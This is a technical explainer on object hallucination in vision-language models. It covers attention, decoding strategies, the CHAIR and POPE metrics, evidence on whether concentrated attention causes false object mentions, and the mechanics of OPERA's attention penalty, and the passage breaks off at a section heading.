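# Attention Penalties and Contrastive Decoding Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models

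## How vision-language models write text and how their hallucinations are counted

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. A user can give it a photograph and ask for a description or ask a question about it. The replies are usually fluent, but they often mention things that are not in the picture, such as a knife on a table that holds only a bowl and a cup. Researchers call this error object hallucination. It was common in the open models used in much of the research. In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had LLaVA-1.5, an open model released that year, describe 500 photographs in detail, and 45 percent of the descriptions named at least one absent object.

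Developers can reduce hallucinations by training the model further on better data, but this is slow and expensive. Two families of methods instead leave the model unchanged and intervene while it generates text. The first penalises attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, when it seems to concentrate in the wrong place. The second, contrastive decoding, runs the model again on a degraded input, such as the same photograph with heavy noise added, and subtracts that run's predictions from the normal ones. Both act at particular points on the path from image to text, so this section describes that path first.

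### From photograph to image tokens

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, a projector and a language decoder (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024, *Paying More Attention to Image*). *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. The projector is a small two-layer network, and the decoder is an open language model called Vicuna.

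The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide. This gives 24 rows of 24 squares, or 576 in total, and the encoder outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each square. The projector then converts each vector to the size of the language model's word vectors, which is 5,120 numbers in the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The converted vectors are called image tokens. The language model receives all 576 of them in one sequence with the text tokens of the user's request, each of which is a word or a piece of a word.

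Some models compress the image before passing it to the language model. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) placed a small transformer called a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. It uses 32 learned query vectors to extract information from the encoder's output, and it passes on 32 vectors however large the image is. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which recur in the experiments on hallucination, use a Q-Former. Their language models therefore receive each image as 32 tokens, compared with 576 in LLaVA-1.5, so a setting that suits one design may not suit the other.

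### Attention and the softmax

The language model is a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. It is a stack of layers, and each layer revises the vector at every position in the sequence by mixing in information from other positions. Attention does the mixing. At each position the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To revise one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position, and divides by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors. The result is the attention score. A function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

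softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The division keeps scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. When a model generates text, a mask also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The weights are therefore positive and sum to 1. Suppose a model is about to write a word and can attend to only three earlier tokens: an image token, the word "table" and a full stop.

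| Token | Score | Weight | Weight if the full stop's score falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image token | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| "table" | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Full stop | 2 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Lowering the full stop's score raises the weight on the image token, even though the image token's own score is unchanged, but most of the freed weight goes to "table". The weights of the image token and "table" would stay in the same ratio, about 1 to 2.7, even if the full stop were removed altogether (0.27 against 0.73), so taking attention away from one token does not by itself direct it to the image.

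Each layer performs this operation several times in parallel. Each parallel copy is called a head and has its own learned matrices for making queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used a stack of six layers with eight heads each. The 7-billion-parameter language models in most hallucination experiments have 32 layers. A model therefore has no single "attention to the image", and anyone measuring or changing it has to specify which layers and heads they mean, or how to combine them.

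### From logits to a sentence

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a decoding strategy picks one token. The model appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts and ranks them by their overall probability. Suppose "cup" has probability 0.5 as the next word and "bowl" has 0.4, but the best word after "cup" has probability 0.4 and the best word after "bowl" has 0.7. Greedy decoding picks "cup" and ends with a pair of words whose probability is 0.20. Beam search with two candidates also keeps "bowl" and finds the pair with probability 0.28. Huang and colleagues keep five candidates.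 Their method lowers the scores of candidates with a suspicious attention pattern, so it needs several to choose from.

Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Without restrictions, any token can come up, and Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, traced incoherent text to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens whose combined probability is substantial. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, often 0.9. Top-k sampling draws from a fixed number of the most likely tokens instead. Maximising probability can also fail. In an open-ended storytelling example, GPT-2 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over when using beam search with 32 candidates. Holtzman and colleagues consider repetition less of a problem where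 the input closely determines the output.

These choices affect how much a model hallucinates before anyone applies a remedy. With answers capped at 64 tokens, Huang and colleagues found absent objects in 30.0 percent of InstructBLIP's captions under greedy decoding and in 21.4 percent under ordinary beam search. For LLaVA-1.5 with a 512-token cap, Liu, Zheng and Chen report 46.6 percent under greedy decoding, 46.4 percent under beam search and 58.2 percent under nucleus sampling. Huang and colleagues report 48.8 percent under nucleus sampling for the same model and cap, so results for the same named baseline can differ by about nine points between papers.

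Sampling is hard to justify for yes-or-no questions. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) describes a photograph without a cell phone. Asked whether there was one, LLaVA-1.5 assigned a probability of 91.2 percent to "No" and 8.8 percent to "Yes". Greedy decoding gets this right every time, while direct sampling gets it wrong about once in eleven tries because of the random draw, not because of vision. Yet *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used direct sampling as its baseline. A gain over that baseline may include improvement that greedy decoding alone would have produced.

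### Scoring captions: CHAIR, recall and F1

The percentages above are CHAIR scores. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed the measure, whose name stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It relies on MSCOCO, or COCO for short, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined every object of 80 types. A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and maps synonyms to the 80 types, so that "player" becomes "person", while a rule for compounds stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. It then compares the result with the objects that appear in the photograph's outlines or in captions by human annotators. There are two scores:

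CHAIR-I = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Lower scores are better for both CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I. Huang and colleagues swap the two formulas in the OPERA paper, but their results follow the usual convention. They report a CHAIR-S of 45.0 and a CHAIR-I of 14.7 for LLaVA-1.5 under greedy decoding, close to the 46.6 and 13.4 reported by Liu, Zheng and Chen, who print the formulas correctly.

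In an invented example, a photograph contains a person, a dining table, a bowl, a cup, an oven and a sink, and the model writes, "A woman stands at a table set with a bowl, a cup and a knife, under a brass lamp." The program finds five objects in the caption: person, dining table, bowl, cup and knife. The knife is not in the picture, so CHAIR-I is 1/5, or 20 percent. Because the caption contains a hallucination, it counts fully towards CHAIR-S. If a second caption in the test names three objects and all three are in its picture, CHAIR-S for the pair is 50 percent and CHAIR-I is 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

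The photograph has no lamp either, but that error is not counted because lamps are not among the 80 types. The count would also miss a wrong colour, a wrong number of objects or a cup on the wrong side of the bowl. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only the outlines, or only the human captions, made hallucination rates too high, because each source omits objects that the other records.

A larger difficulty is that a model can improve its CHAIR score by saying less. "A woman stands at a table" would score a perfect zero for the kitchen photograph. Object recall, the share of objects really in the image that the caption mentions, exposes this. The long caption names four of the six objects, a recall of 67 percent, and the short one names two, or 33 percent. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall beside CHAIR for exactly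 this purpose. Other researchers use F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of mentioned objects that are really there:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The long caption has a precision of 80 percent and an F1 of 73 percent. The short one has a precision of 100 percent and an F1 of 50 percent, so it scores better on CHAIR but much worse on F1.

Real models show the same effect of length. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave five models two nearly synonymous requests. When they changed "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the original LLaVA's captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average and its CHAIR-S rose from 32.7 to 62.7. InstructBLIP scored 3.4 on the second request, but its captions averaged fewer than eight words. Rohrbach and colleagues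 had seen no clear link between length and hallucination in 2018, when captions were about nine words long and left little room for hallucination. Researchers now usually fix the request and the cap on length to make scores easier to compare, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses a cap of 512 tokens. However, a method can still improve its score by shortening the text below the cap.

### Scoring yes-or-no answers: POPE

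Li, Du and colleagues responded to these problems with POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. It replaces the caption with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Their main test has 500 COCO photographs with six questions each. Three questions concern objects that are present, and three concern objects that are not, so that half the correct answers are yes. The absent objects come from one of three sources, which researchers call splits:

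- In the random split, the program picks any absent object.
- In the popular split, it picks the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- In the adversarial split, it picks absent objects that most often occur together with the ones in the photograph, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop and a mouse.

The adversarial questions are the hardest because guessing from context fails most often on them. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has an F1 of 87.3 on the random split, 86.1 on the popular split and 84.2 on the adversarial split, according to its developers. Leng and colleagues use a larger version of the benchmark, which adds photographs from two other collections and has 27,000 questions in total.

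In POPE, precision is the share of yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects for which the model answers yes. This recall differs from a caption's object recall because the question supplies the object's name. Even a model that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 66.7, since its precision is 50 percent and its recall is 100 percent. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models in the original test, answered yes to every question on the popular and adversarial splits.

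That floor weakens one argument for POPE, that its scores stay stable when the question is reworded. Li, Du and colleagues tried four wordings on the original LLaVA and found a standard deviation of 0.78 for F1, against 3.22 for CHAIR-I under four caption requests. But LLaVA answered yes to at least 95 percent of the questions in their main test, and all four F1 scores lie between 66.7 and 68.7. A model stuck near the floor would look stable under any wording. Their check of POPE against captions is better evidence, since only five of the 1,445 objects to which MiniGPT-4 had answered no appeared in its captions.

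POPE accuracy also combines two kinds of error, affirming an absent object and missing a present one. Yin and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5, under greedy decoding on the random COCO split, was right 87.1 percent of the time and answered yes 39.2 percent of the time. Since half the correct answers are yes, these figures imply that out of 100 questions, the model wrongly affirmed about one absent object and missed about 12 present ones. Nearly all the possible improvement on that split would therefore come from answering yes more often, because the model rarely hallucinated in the ordinary sense.

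Shifting the threshold between yes and no can raise a model's POPE score without improving its perception of the image. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.45 when asked about a half-hidden chair that is in the image, and 0.30 when asked about a chair that is not. It answers no to both and gets one wrong. If an adjustment makes it answer yes from 0.40 upwards, it gets both right. The same adjustment would lower the score of a model that already says yes too often, so POPE results should be reported with the share of yes answers. POPE also doesn't test long text, and Huang and colleagues, whose method targets long descriptions, found only marginal gains on it.

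### Attributes and relations

Neither CHAIR nor POPE detects when a model calls a red car blue or places a dog on the wrong side of a fence. Leng and colleagues cover part of this gap with MME, a general test of vision-language models that has separate sets of questions on existence, count, position and colour. AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images, covers more of it with yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations. *AMBER* (2023) reports an F1 of only about 0.8 on attributes for the best model and an accuracy of around 0.7 on relations for most models, where guessing would be right about half the time if yes and no were equally common. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) describes AMBER's captioning part, which scores hallucinated objects much as CHAIR does and adds a score called Cover, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions. Cover measures object recall, so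 a model that avoids errors by writing very little scores poorly on it.

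## What counts as over-weighted attention, and whether it signals hallucination

A method that penalises attention needs a rule for deciding when a token receives too much of it. Some token always receives the most, so a large weight alone is not a fault. Researchers have targeted four things: particular tokens in the generated text, attention sinks, the generated text as a whole, and image patches irrelevant to the question. These contribute different things to the model's output, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

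### Four kinds of over-weighted attention

Huang and colleagues plotted attention weights as a grid, with a row for each generated token and a column for each earlier token. Some columns are bright throughout because successive tokens attend strongly to the same earlier token, often a full stop or a quotation mark. They suppose that the model gathers the content of the preceding text in this token, which they call a summary token. In their example, a caption mentions a road and the model then adds cars that are not in the picture. On their account, the model adds the cars because the words after the summary token rely more on the gist of the previous sentence than on the image, and roads usually have cars.

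An attention sink also receives a lot of attention, but it does so regardless of what the text is about. The standard example is the start token, which opens the input and has no meaning of its own. A head has to distribute all of its weight even when no earlier token is useful, and the start token is available at every step. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work reporting that a sink's value vector is close to zero. Even a very large weight on a sink therefore adds almost nothing to the head's output. A summary token, as Huang and colleagues describe it, would mislead the model by passing on incomplete information, whereas a sink passes on hardly any. Researchers have described full stops as both summary tokens and sinks, and the weight on a full stop is not enough to tell which role it plays.

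The third target is the balance between text and image. Liu, Zheng and Chen use the term "text inertia" for cases where a model names the same false object even after they remove the image and keep only the preceding text. For example, a model that has written "The kitchen has a sink, an oven and" might continue with "a microwave" whether or not it has a photograph. Their concern is that the text as a whole outweighs the image, even if no single word receives much attention.

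Finally, some attention goes to the wrong part of the image. Zhang, Martin and colleagues define a visual attention sink as an image token that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly, and that lies outside the object the question is about. In a model with 576 image tokens, such a token would receive at least 17 percent of the attention on the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, they found an average of 3.9 visual sinks per image, which together held 66 percent of the attention on the image in the layer where sinks were strongest. A measure of total attention to the image would not distinguish attention to these sinks from attention to the relevant object.

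### The argument for a penalty

The case for penalising attention has four premises:

1. Concentration: while the model writes, its attention concentrates on tokens of one of these kinds.
2. Neglect: as a result, the image has too little influence on the next word.
3. Cause: this neglect leads the model to name absent objects.
4. Remedy: reducing the concentration restores the influence of the image and prevents the errors.

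The concentration premise is the easiest to confirm, but it also holds for models that are working well. Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about small details in photographs. On average, 54 percent of the attention from each question went to a single text token, yet the model answered 73 percent of the questions correctly. The argument therefore depends on the other three premises, which are claims about cause and effect. If concentrated attention only tends to appear near hallucinations, it may be a useful warning sign, but removing it won't necessarily remove the error.

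### Hallucinations that follow punctuation

Much of the original evidence concerns timing. Huang and colleagues found that hallucinations often start within ten tokens of a columnar pattern. They also split descriptions of 5,000 COCO images at the summary tokens and calculated CHAIR for each piece. The scores got worse as the number of preceding summary tokens rose. Their explanation is that the image tokens come near the start of the sequence and one summary token cannot hold all the detail of what came before it, so the model would lose more of the image information each time it relies on a summary.

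Shukla and Kira (2026) report an even closer association in *SAGE*. On COCO and a second benchmark, HalluBench, 88.4 percent of hallucination errors occurred within five tokens after a sink token. However, the method identifies sink tokens from a fixed list of punctuation marks and light conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and captions are full of these. The invented caption in the previous section was "A woman stands at a table set with a bowl, a cup and a knife, under a brass lamp." If each word and punctuation mark is one token and another sentence comes before the caption, 16 of its 22 tokens fall within five tokens after a sink token. These include four of the six objects, among them the woman and the cup, which are really there.

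The 88.4 percent figure is therefore hard to interpret, because Shukla and Kira do not give the corresponding figure for correct object words. They use sink tokens to decide when to check whether the text still matches the image. A correlation may be enough for that purpose, but a penalty requires more than a correlation.

The rising CHAIR scores that Huang and colleagues report have a similar weakness. Text that follows more summary tokens also comes later in the description, when the model may already have named the large, obvious objects and be guessing at the rest. Summary tokens could therefore accumulate alongside the errors without causing them. Neither result measures how much the image influenced the words in question, so neither tests the neglect premise.

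### The same false object without the image

Liu, Zheng and Chen went further by removing the image from the input. They had three models describe COCO photographs and used CHAIR to find the hallucinated objects. For each one, they cut the description off just before the object's name and had the model continue from only the request and the truncated text. GPT-4 then judged whether the next ten tokens named the same object, allowing for synonyms. In a test with 500 samples, a substantial proportion of the hallucinated objects reappeared.

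This is better evidence than timing because the experimenters intervened. With the image gone, the preceding text was enough to produce those errors. But that does not quite establish that the model neglected the image in the original run. A blurred grey box in the photograph may also have favoured "microwave", so that text and image both contributed to the mistake. It would also help to know how often real objects reappear when the image is removed. After "a plate with a knife and", most language models would write "a fork", and they would usually be right. If real objects reappeared as often as false ones, the test would show that captions are predictable, but nothing specific to hallucination.

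The model wrote the truncated text while it still had the image, so the text contains information from the picture. Removing the image tokens therefore doesn't leave the model purely guessing.

For the link to attention, Liu, Zheng and Chen rely on a separate measurement, which shows that image tokens make up a large part of LLaVA's input but receive a disproportionately small share of its attention during generation. This is directly relevant to the premise that the model neglects the image, but a low share of attention is not the same as low influence. If most of the remaining attention goes to a start token whose value vector is near zero, the image may still supply much of the head's output.

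### Low image attention and the position of a word

If neglecting the image causes hallucination, false objects should receive less image attention than real ones. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026), which presents a method called BRACS, tested this on about 3,000 object mentions from 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5. The researchers calculated the average attention score between each mention and the image tokens, then sorted the mentions by score into nine groups of equal size. About 28 percent of the mentions in the least attended group were hallucinations, compared with 9 to 12 percent in the more attended groups.

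Two other analyses of LLaVA-1.5 also found stronger attention to the image for real objects than for hallucinated ones. In *AdaIAT*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) collected 22,015 real and 9,473 hallucinated object tokens from captions of 10,000 COCO images. In layers 5 to 18, attention to the image was typically 1 to 1.5 times as strong for the real objects as for the hallucinated ones. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) had earlier reported the same pattern in the share of each head's attention that goes to the image.

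The BRACS measurement is hard to interpret because it uses scores from before the softmax. Adding the same amount to every score in a head leaves all its weights unchanged, so the image can have a low score and still receive a normal share of the attention. A more serious problem is that all three analyses pool words from every part of the caption, and a word's position is related both to its image attention and to its chance of being false.

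In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) compared image attention for real and hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 5,000 COCO images. They averaged the attention to the 20 most attended image patches over all heads in layers 5 to 18. Attention fell as the caption went on for both kinds of object, and hallucinated objects tended to appear later. Real objects had the higher average when all positions were pooled, but at most fixed positions hallucinated objects received as much attention as real ones or more. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

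The following invented figures show how it arises. At each position, hallucinated objects have two points more image attention than real ones.

| Position in the caption | Real objects | Mean image attention, real | Hallucinated objects | Mean image attention, hallucinated | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 700 | 30% | 70 | 32% | 9% |
| Late | 300 | 14% | 120 | 16% | 29% |
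| All positions | 1,000 | 25.2% | 190 | 21.9% | 16% |

In the bottom row, real objects receive more attention by over three points, but only because 70 percent of them are early, compared with 37 percent of the hallucinated ones. Sorting these mentions by attention would also produce a pattern much like the one Jana and colleagues found. Of the 420 mentions with low attention, 29 percent are hallucinations, compared with 9 percent of the other 770, even though hallucinated objects receive more attention than real ones at every position. This doesn't prove that their result comes from position, but their analysis doesn't rule it out, and they note that attention to the image declines as the text gets longer.

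Image attention also depends on whether an object has already been mentioned. It is stronger for first mentions than for repeated ones, and hallucinated objects usually appear only once. The real objects at any given position therefore include more repetitions, which lowers their average attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. This most careful comparison suggests that both receive about the same image attention in these layers, so it would be a mistake to replace the old claim with its opposite.

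A defender of the neglect premise could reply that position is part of the mechanism, because the growing text may draw attention away from the image and so make late objects less reliable. Comparing words at the same position would then remove some of the variation that matters, but not all of it, since attention also varies among those words. If weak attention to the image caused hallucination, false objects should on average have less of it than real ones at the same position, and they don't. The reply could still hold if only certain heads matter, because an average over all heads could hide their effect.

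There is some evidence for that last possibility. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a detector on the attention of individual heads, the model's confidence, and external facts such as position and repetition. They measured its quality by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real object above a random hallucinated one, where guessing gives 50 percent. The full detector reached 93.5 percent. Replacing the attention features with noise reduced this to 82.8 percent, while replacing all the external facts reduced it only to 92.1 percent. So attention does contain information about hallucination, but that information is in the pattern across heads and layers, and most of it is lost in the total. The detector still relied partly on position. On a test set where hallucinations appeared unusually early and real objects unusually late, its accuracy was 62.3 percent, where guessing would give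 about 50 percent.

The same difficulty affects a result that seems to contradict text inertia. Zhong and colleagues found that attention to the generated text was 1.5 to 2.5 times as strong for real objects as for hallucinated ones. However, they measured the average attention per generated token. If a head always gives 30 percent of its weight to the generated text, each token receives an average of 1 percent after 30 tokens and 0.5 percent after 60. Hallucinated words tend to come later, so they would tend to show less attention per token even if the model's reliance on its own text did not change.

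### What the attended patches contain

The analyses so far concern early and middle layers, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, examined later ones. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images and found that when the model names an object, its attention to the image peaks in layers 20 to 27. In those layers, image attention did not differ systematically between real and hallucinated objects, and it was far lower for other words. In the supplement, they repeat the comparison on a larger LLaVA-1.5, Shikra and Qwen2-VL, and report no statistically significant difference in any of the four models.

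Wang and colleagues also pool words from all positions, but this is probably less of a problem in the layers they study. Zohrabi and colleagues found that image attention in the last ten layers stays fairly stable as the caption grows, and that it is sometimes higher for hallucinated objects than for real ones. The difference in layers may explain why some researchers find weaker image attention for hallucinated objects and others do not. A general shortage of attention to the image does not seem to account for hallucination.

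To see what the model was attending to, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens. This technique takes an image token's vector from an intermediate layer and applies the model's output layer, which normally turns the final vector into logits, to get a list of words the vector resembles. For a real suitcase, the most attended patches produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When the model hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not produce the word for a phone. In an example from the supplement, it hallucinated a handbag while attending to folds in clothing, for which the logit lens gave "bottle".

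They then masked the most attended patches in the photograph and had the model describe it again. In about two thirds of cases the false object disappeared from the description, which suggests that an ambiguous part of the image had prompted it. In the remaining third it stayed, and the attention moved to other patches. In a typical example, the model wrote "microwave" when describing a kitchen, even though the attended patch decoded as "vent", which fits what was there.

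This experiment tests the causal premise more directly than any comparison of averages. In the first and larger group, the model relied on the image and misread it, so a penalty on text would address the wrong problem, and stronger attention to the same patches could reinforce the mistake. The second group resembles text inertia, since the model's expectations about a kitchen override the evidence. The two-to-one ratio is approximate, because masking makes the model write a new description, and an object can drop out for unrelated reasons. When the false handbag disappeared, the number of parked cars in the caption also changed from one to two. Masking the same number of random patches would show how often objects drop out by chance.

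Other work also emphasizes the location of attention over its amount. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) measures how widely attention spreads over the regions of an image, and finds that attention drifts to irrelevant regions for hallucinated objects but stays on matching regions for real ones. This fits the logit-lens results, although Wang and colleagues describe attention settling on specific patches for both real and hallucinated objects.

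A wrong answer also doesn't imply that the visual information was missing. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied how ten vision-language models handle images that conflict with expectation, such as a blue banana that a model calls yellow. Models that answered wrongly encoded the visual evidence as strongly as models that answered correctly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) likewise concludes that models often encode reliable evidence but underuse it. These findings are compatible with a weaker form of the neglect premise, in which the image loses influence after the model encodes the evidence and before it chooses a word. In that case, the attention weight on the image tokens is a poor measure of the loss.

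The kind of task may also matter. Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Modality Bias in LVLMs*, compared attention to the image with attention to the user's request in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. The models attended mainly to the image when they named false objects in descriptions, but mainly to the request when they gave wrong yes-or-no answers about an object. Zheng and Zhang averaged over hallucinated tokens only, so their figures do not show whether attention differs for correct answers, and a long description may require more attention to the image than a short question does. Still, the results give little reason to assume that models make errors in the same way on captions and POPE questions.

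### What happens when attention changes

To test the remedy premise, someone has to change the attention and see whether the output improves. Zhang, Martin and colleagues did this in detail for sinks. They found that an image token becomes a sink when its key vector points in the same direction as the key of the model's main text sink, after subtracting the average image key from both. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key drew 91 to 97 percent of the attention on the image to those tokens. So a sink token attracts attention because of its key's direction, regardless of what its patch shows.

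They then edited the keys of the visual sinks to remove this pull. In the four affected models whose layers can all attend to the whole input, the freed attention went back to the text sink, whose share rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. Attention to the relevant object did not change, and accuracy changed by at most three points. They also forced the freed attention onto the image, which raised attention to the relevant object by up to 2.6 times but left accuracy unchanged.

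The premise behind the remedy fails for these sinks because, although attention does concentrate on them, they pass on so little that removing them hardly affects the answer. However, the test used questions about small details, so it doesn't directly measure false objects in long captions. The Gemma-4 models also behaved differently. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens and can't reach the text sink, so image tokens act as sinks instead. Those image tokens have values of ordinary size, and editing them did disturb the output.

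A smaller test that measured hallucination supports the same conclusion. *Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) added explicit masking of visual sinks to its own method for steering LLaVA-1.5, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench went from 45.63 to 45.58 percent. The method already selects heads in which sinks rarely dominate, so masking could change little. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes that earlier work widely assumes that removing or redistributing sink attention suppresses hallucination. It proposes a variant of the neglect premise, in which the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the input, draws attention away from both the image and the user's text.

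If attention weights are a poor guide to influence, a better measure should account for the effect of changing a weight. In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define saliency as the absolute value of an attention weight multiplied by its gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes with that weight. Suppose two earlier words both have a weight of 0.2, but their gradients are 1.5 and 0.05. Their saliencies are 0.30 and 0.01, so the first matters far more to the prediction. An attention sink whose value vector is near zero would tend to have a large weight but low saliency.

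In one example from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2-VL describes a room with striped wallpaper. The attention maps for the correct word "wallpaper" and the false word "blue" look similar, but the saliency maps show that the correct word depends strongly on the preceding output and that this dependence drops sharply for the false word. The researchers report significant differences of this kind in both Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, and conclude that hallucination begins when the model stops relying on its own recent text. Saliency reflects influence better than a raw attention weight does, but it uses gradients, which describe only the effect of a very small change. Low saliency could still accompany an error without causing it.

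The remedy from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues is a more direct test, and it is contrary to the idea of text inertia. One part of it increases attention to the most recently generated tokens. With this part alone, they report a CHAIR-S of 38.4 for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 51.0 for ordinary beam search, and almost the same object recall (75.4 and 75.2 percent). Zhong and colleagues also increased attention to the generated text, with a strength adapted to each head, and reduced CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 by a relative 35.8 percent.

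These results make it hard to argue that the generated text simply receives too much attention. Liu, Zheng and Chen also reduce hallucination, but by amplifying attention to the image tokens, which leaves a smaller share for the text. Since CHAIR can improve whether the text gains or loses attention, a better score after the text loses attention does not establish that it was over-weighted.

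## Penalising candidate text whose attention piles up on one token

Huang and colleagues based their decoding method, OPERA, on their observation about summary tokens. During beam search, OPERA lowers a candidate text's score when successive tokens attend strongly to the same earlier token. It reads the model's attention weights but does not change them. If the pattern persists despite this penalty, OPERA deletes the latest stretch of text and tries a different continuation.

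### Computing the penalty

OPERA measures the pattern in five steps:

1. Take a grid of attention weights among the most recently generated tokens, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. This local window leaves out the image and the user's request.
2. In each cell, keep the largest weight that any attention head assigns, then renormalise the values.
3. Multiply every weight by a scaling factor σ, which is 50 by default.
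4. Multiply the scaled weights down each column, starting with the token's attention to itself and ending with the latest token's attention to it.
5. Take the largest of these products. This is the over-trust penalty, φ.

If ω(i, j) is the weight that token i places on token j, and the latest token in the window is n, then

φ = the maximum over j of σω(j, j) × σω(j+1, j) × … × σω(n, j)

Suppose a model mentions a road, then writes a full stop and the words "There are". The table gives invented attention weights for a window of these three tokens.

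| Attention from | To the full stop | To "There" | To "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.05 | | |
| "There" | 0.04 | 0.02 | |
| "are" | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Product after scaling by 50 | 2.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 7.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |

The full stop has the largest product, so φ is 7.5. If its three weights had each been 0.01, its product would have been 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Each new token multiplies a column's product by σ = 50 times the attention weight it places on that column, so the product grows if the weight is above 1/σ, or 0.02, and shrinks if it is below. Huang and colleagues chose σ so that strong patterns would give factors above 1 and weaker attention would give factors below 1.

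Multiplying the weights makes the measure sensitive to persistent attention. Weights of 0.10, 0.015 and 0.005 add up to 0.12, as the full stop's weights in the table do, but their scaled product is only 0.94. One strong weight does not produce a large product if the following tokens attend elsewhere. If attention persists at a steady weight of 0.04, the product doubles with every token, reaching 32 after five tokens and 1,024 after ten.

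The formula does not specify a layer. According to *DOPRA* (Wei and Zhang, 2024), OPERA uses only the last layer, which is layer 32 in these models.

### How the penalty changes the choice of words

OPERA keeps five partial texts, or beams, and considers the five most likely next tokens for each, which makes 25 candidates. It runs each candidate through the model to obtain that token's row of attention weights, calculates φ with the new row included, and subtracts αφ from the candidate's logit. The penalty weight α is 1 by default. The probabilities then come from

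softmax(logits − αφ)

Continuing the example, suppose "cars" has a logit of 12 and "trees" has 11.5. "Cars" places a weight of 0.04 on the full stop, which raises the full stop's product from 7.5 to 15. "Trees" places only 0.01 on it, which lowers the product to 3.75. If the full stop's column still has the largest product in both cases, subtracting that product reduces the logit for "cars" to −3 and the logit for "trees" to 7.75, so "trees" now scores higher.

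If both words had placed a weight of 0.03 on the full stop, φ would have been 11.25 for each. Both logits would have fallen by the same amount, and the softmax probabilities would not have changed, because they depend only on the differences between logits. However large φ is, the penalty changes the probabilities only if φ differs between candidates.

The attention that led the model to propose "cars" is in the row for "are", which "cars" and "trees" share. The row for "cars" shows where the model attends when it predicts the word after "cars". Among the continuations of a single beam, OPERA therefore favours the word after which the model would attend less to the summary token, not the word that the model based more closely on the image. The shared rows still matter because they multiply the difference. If the full stop's product had been 0.5 instead of 7.5, the same two weights would have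 changed it to 1 and 0.25, a difference that would rarely reverse a ranking.

It is harder to tell from the paper how the penalty affects the ranking of beams. Huang and colleagues describe it as part of the beam score, so a text that accumulates large penalties should fall behind the others. But their formula subtracts the penalty before applying the softmax. If the softmax is applied to each beam separately, a penalty shared by all of a beam's candidates cancels out and does not change the beam's rank.

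### The delay and the rollback

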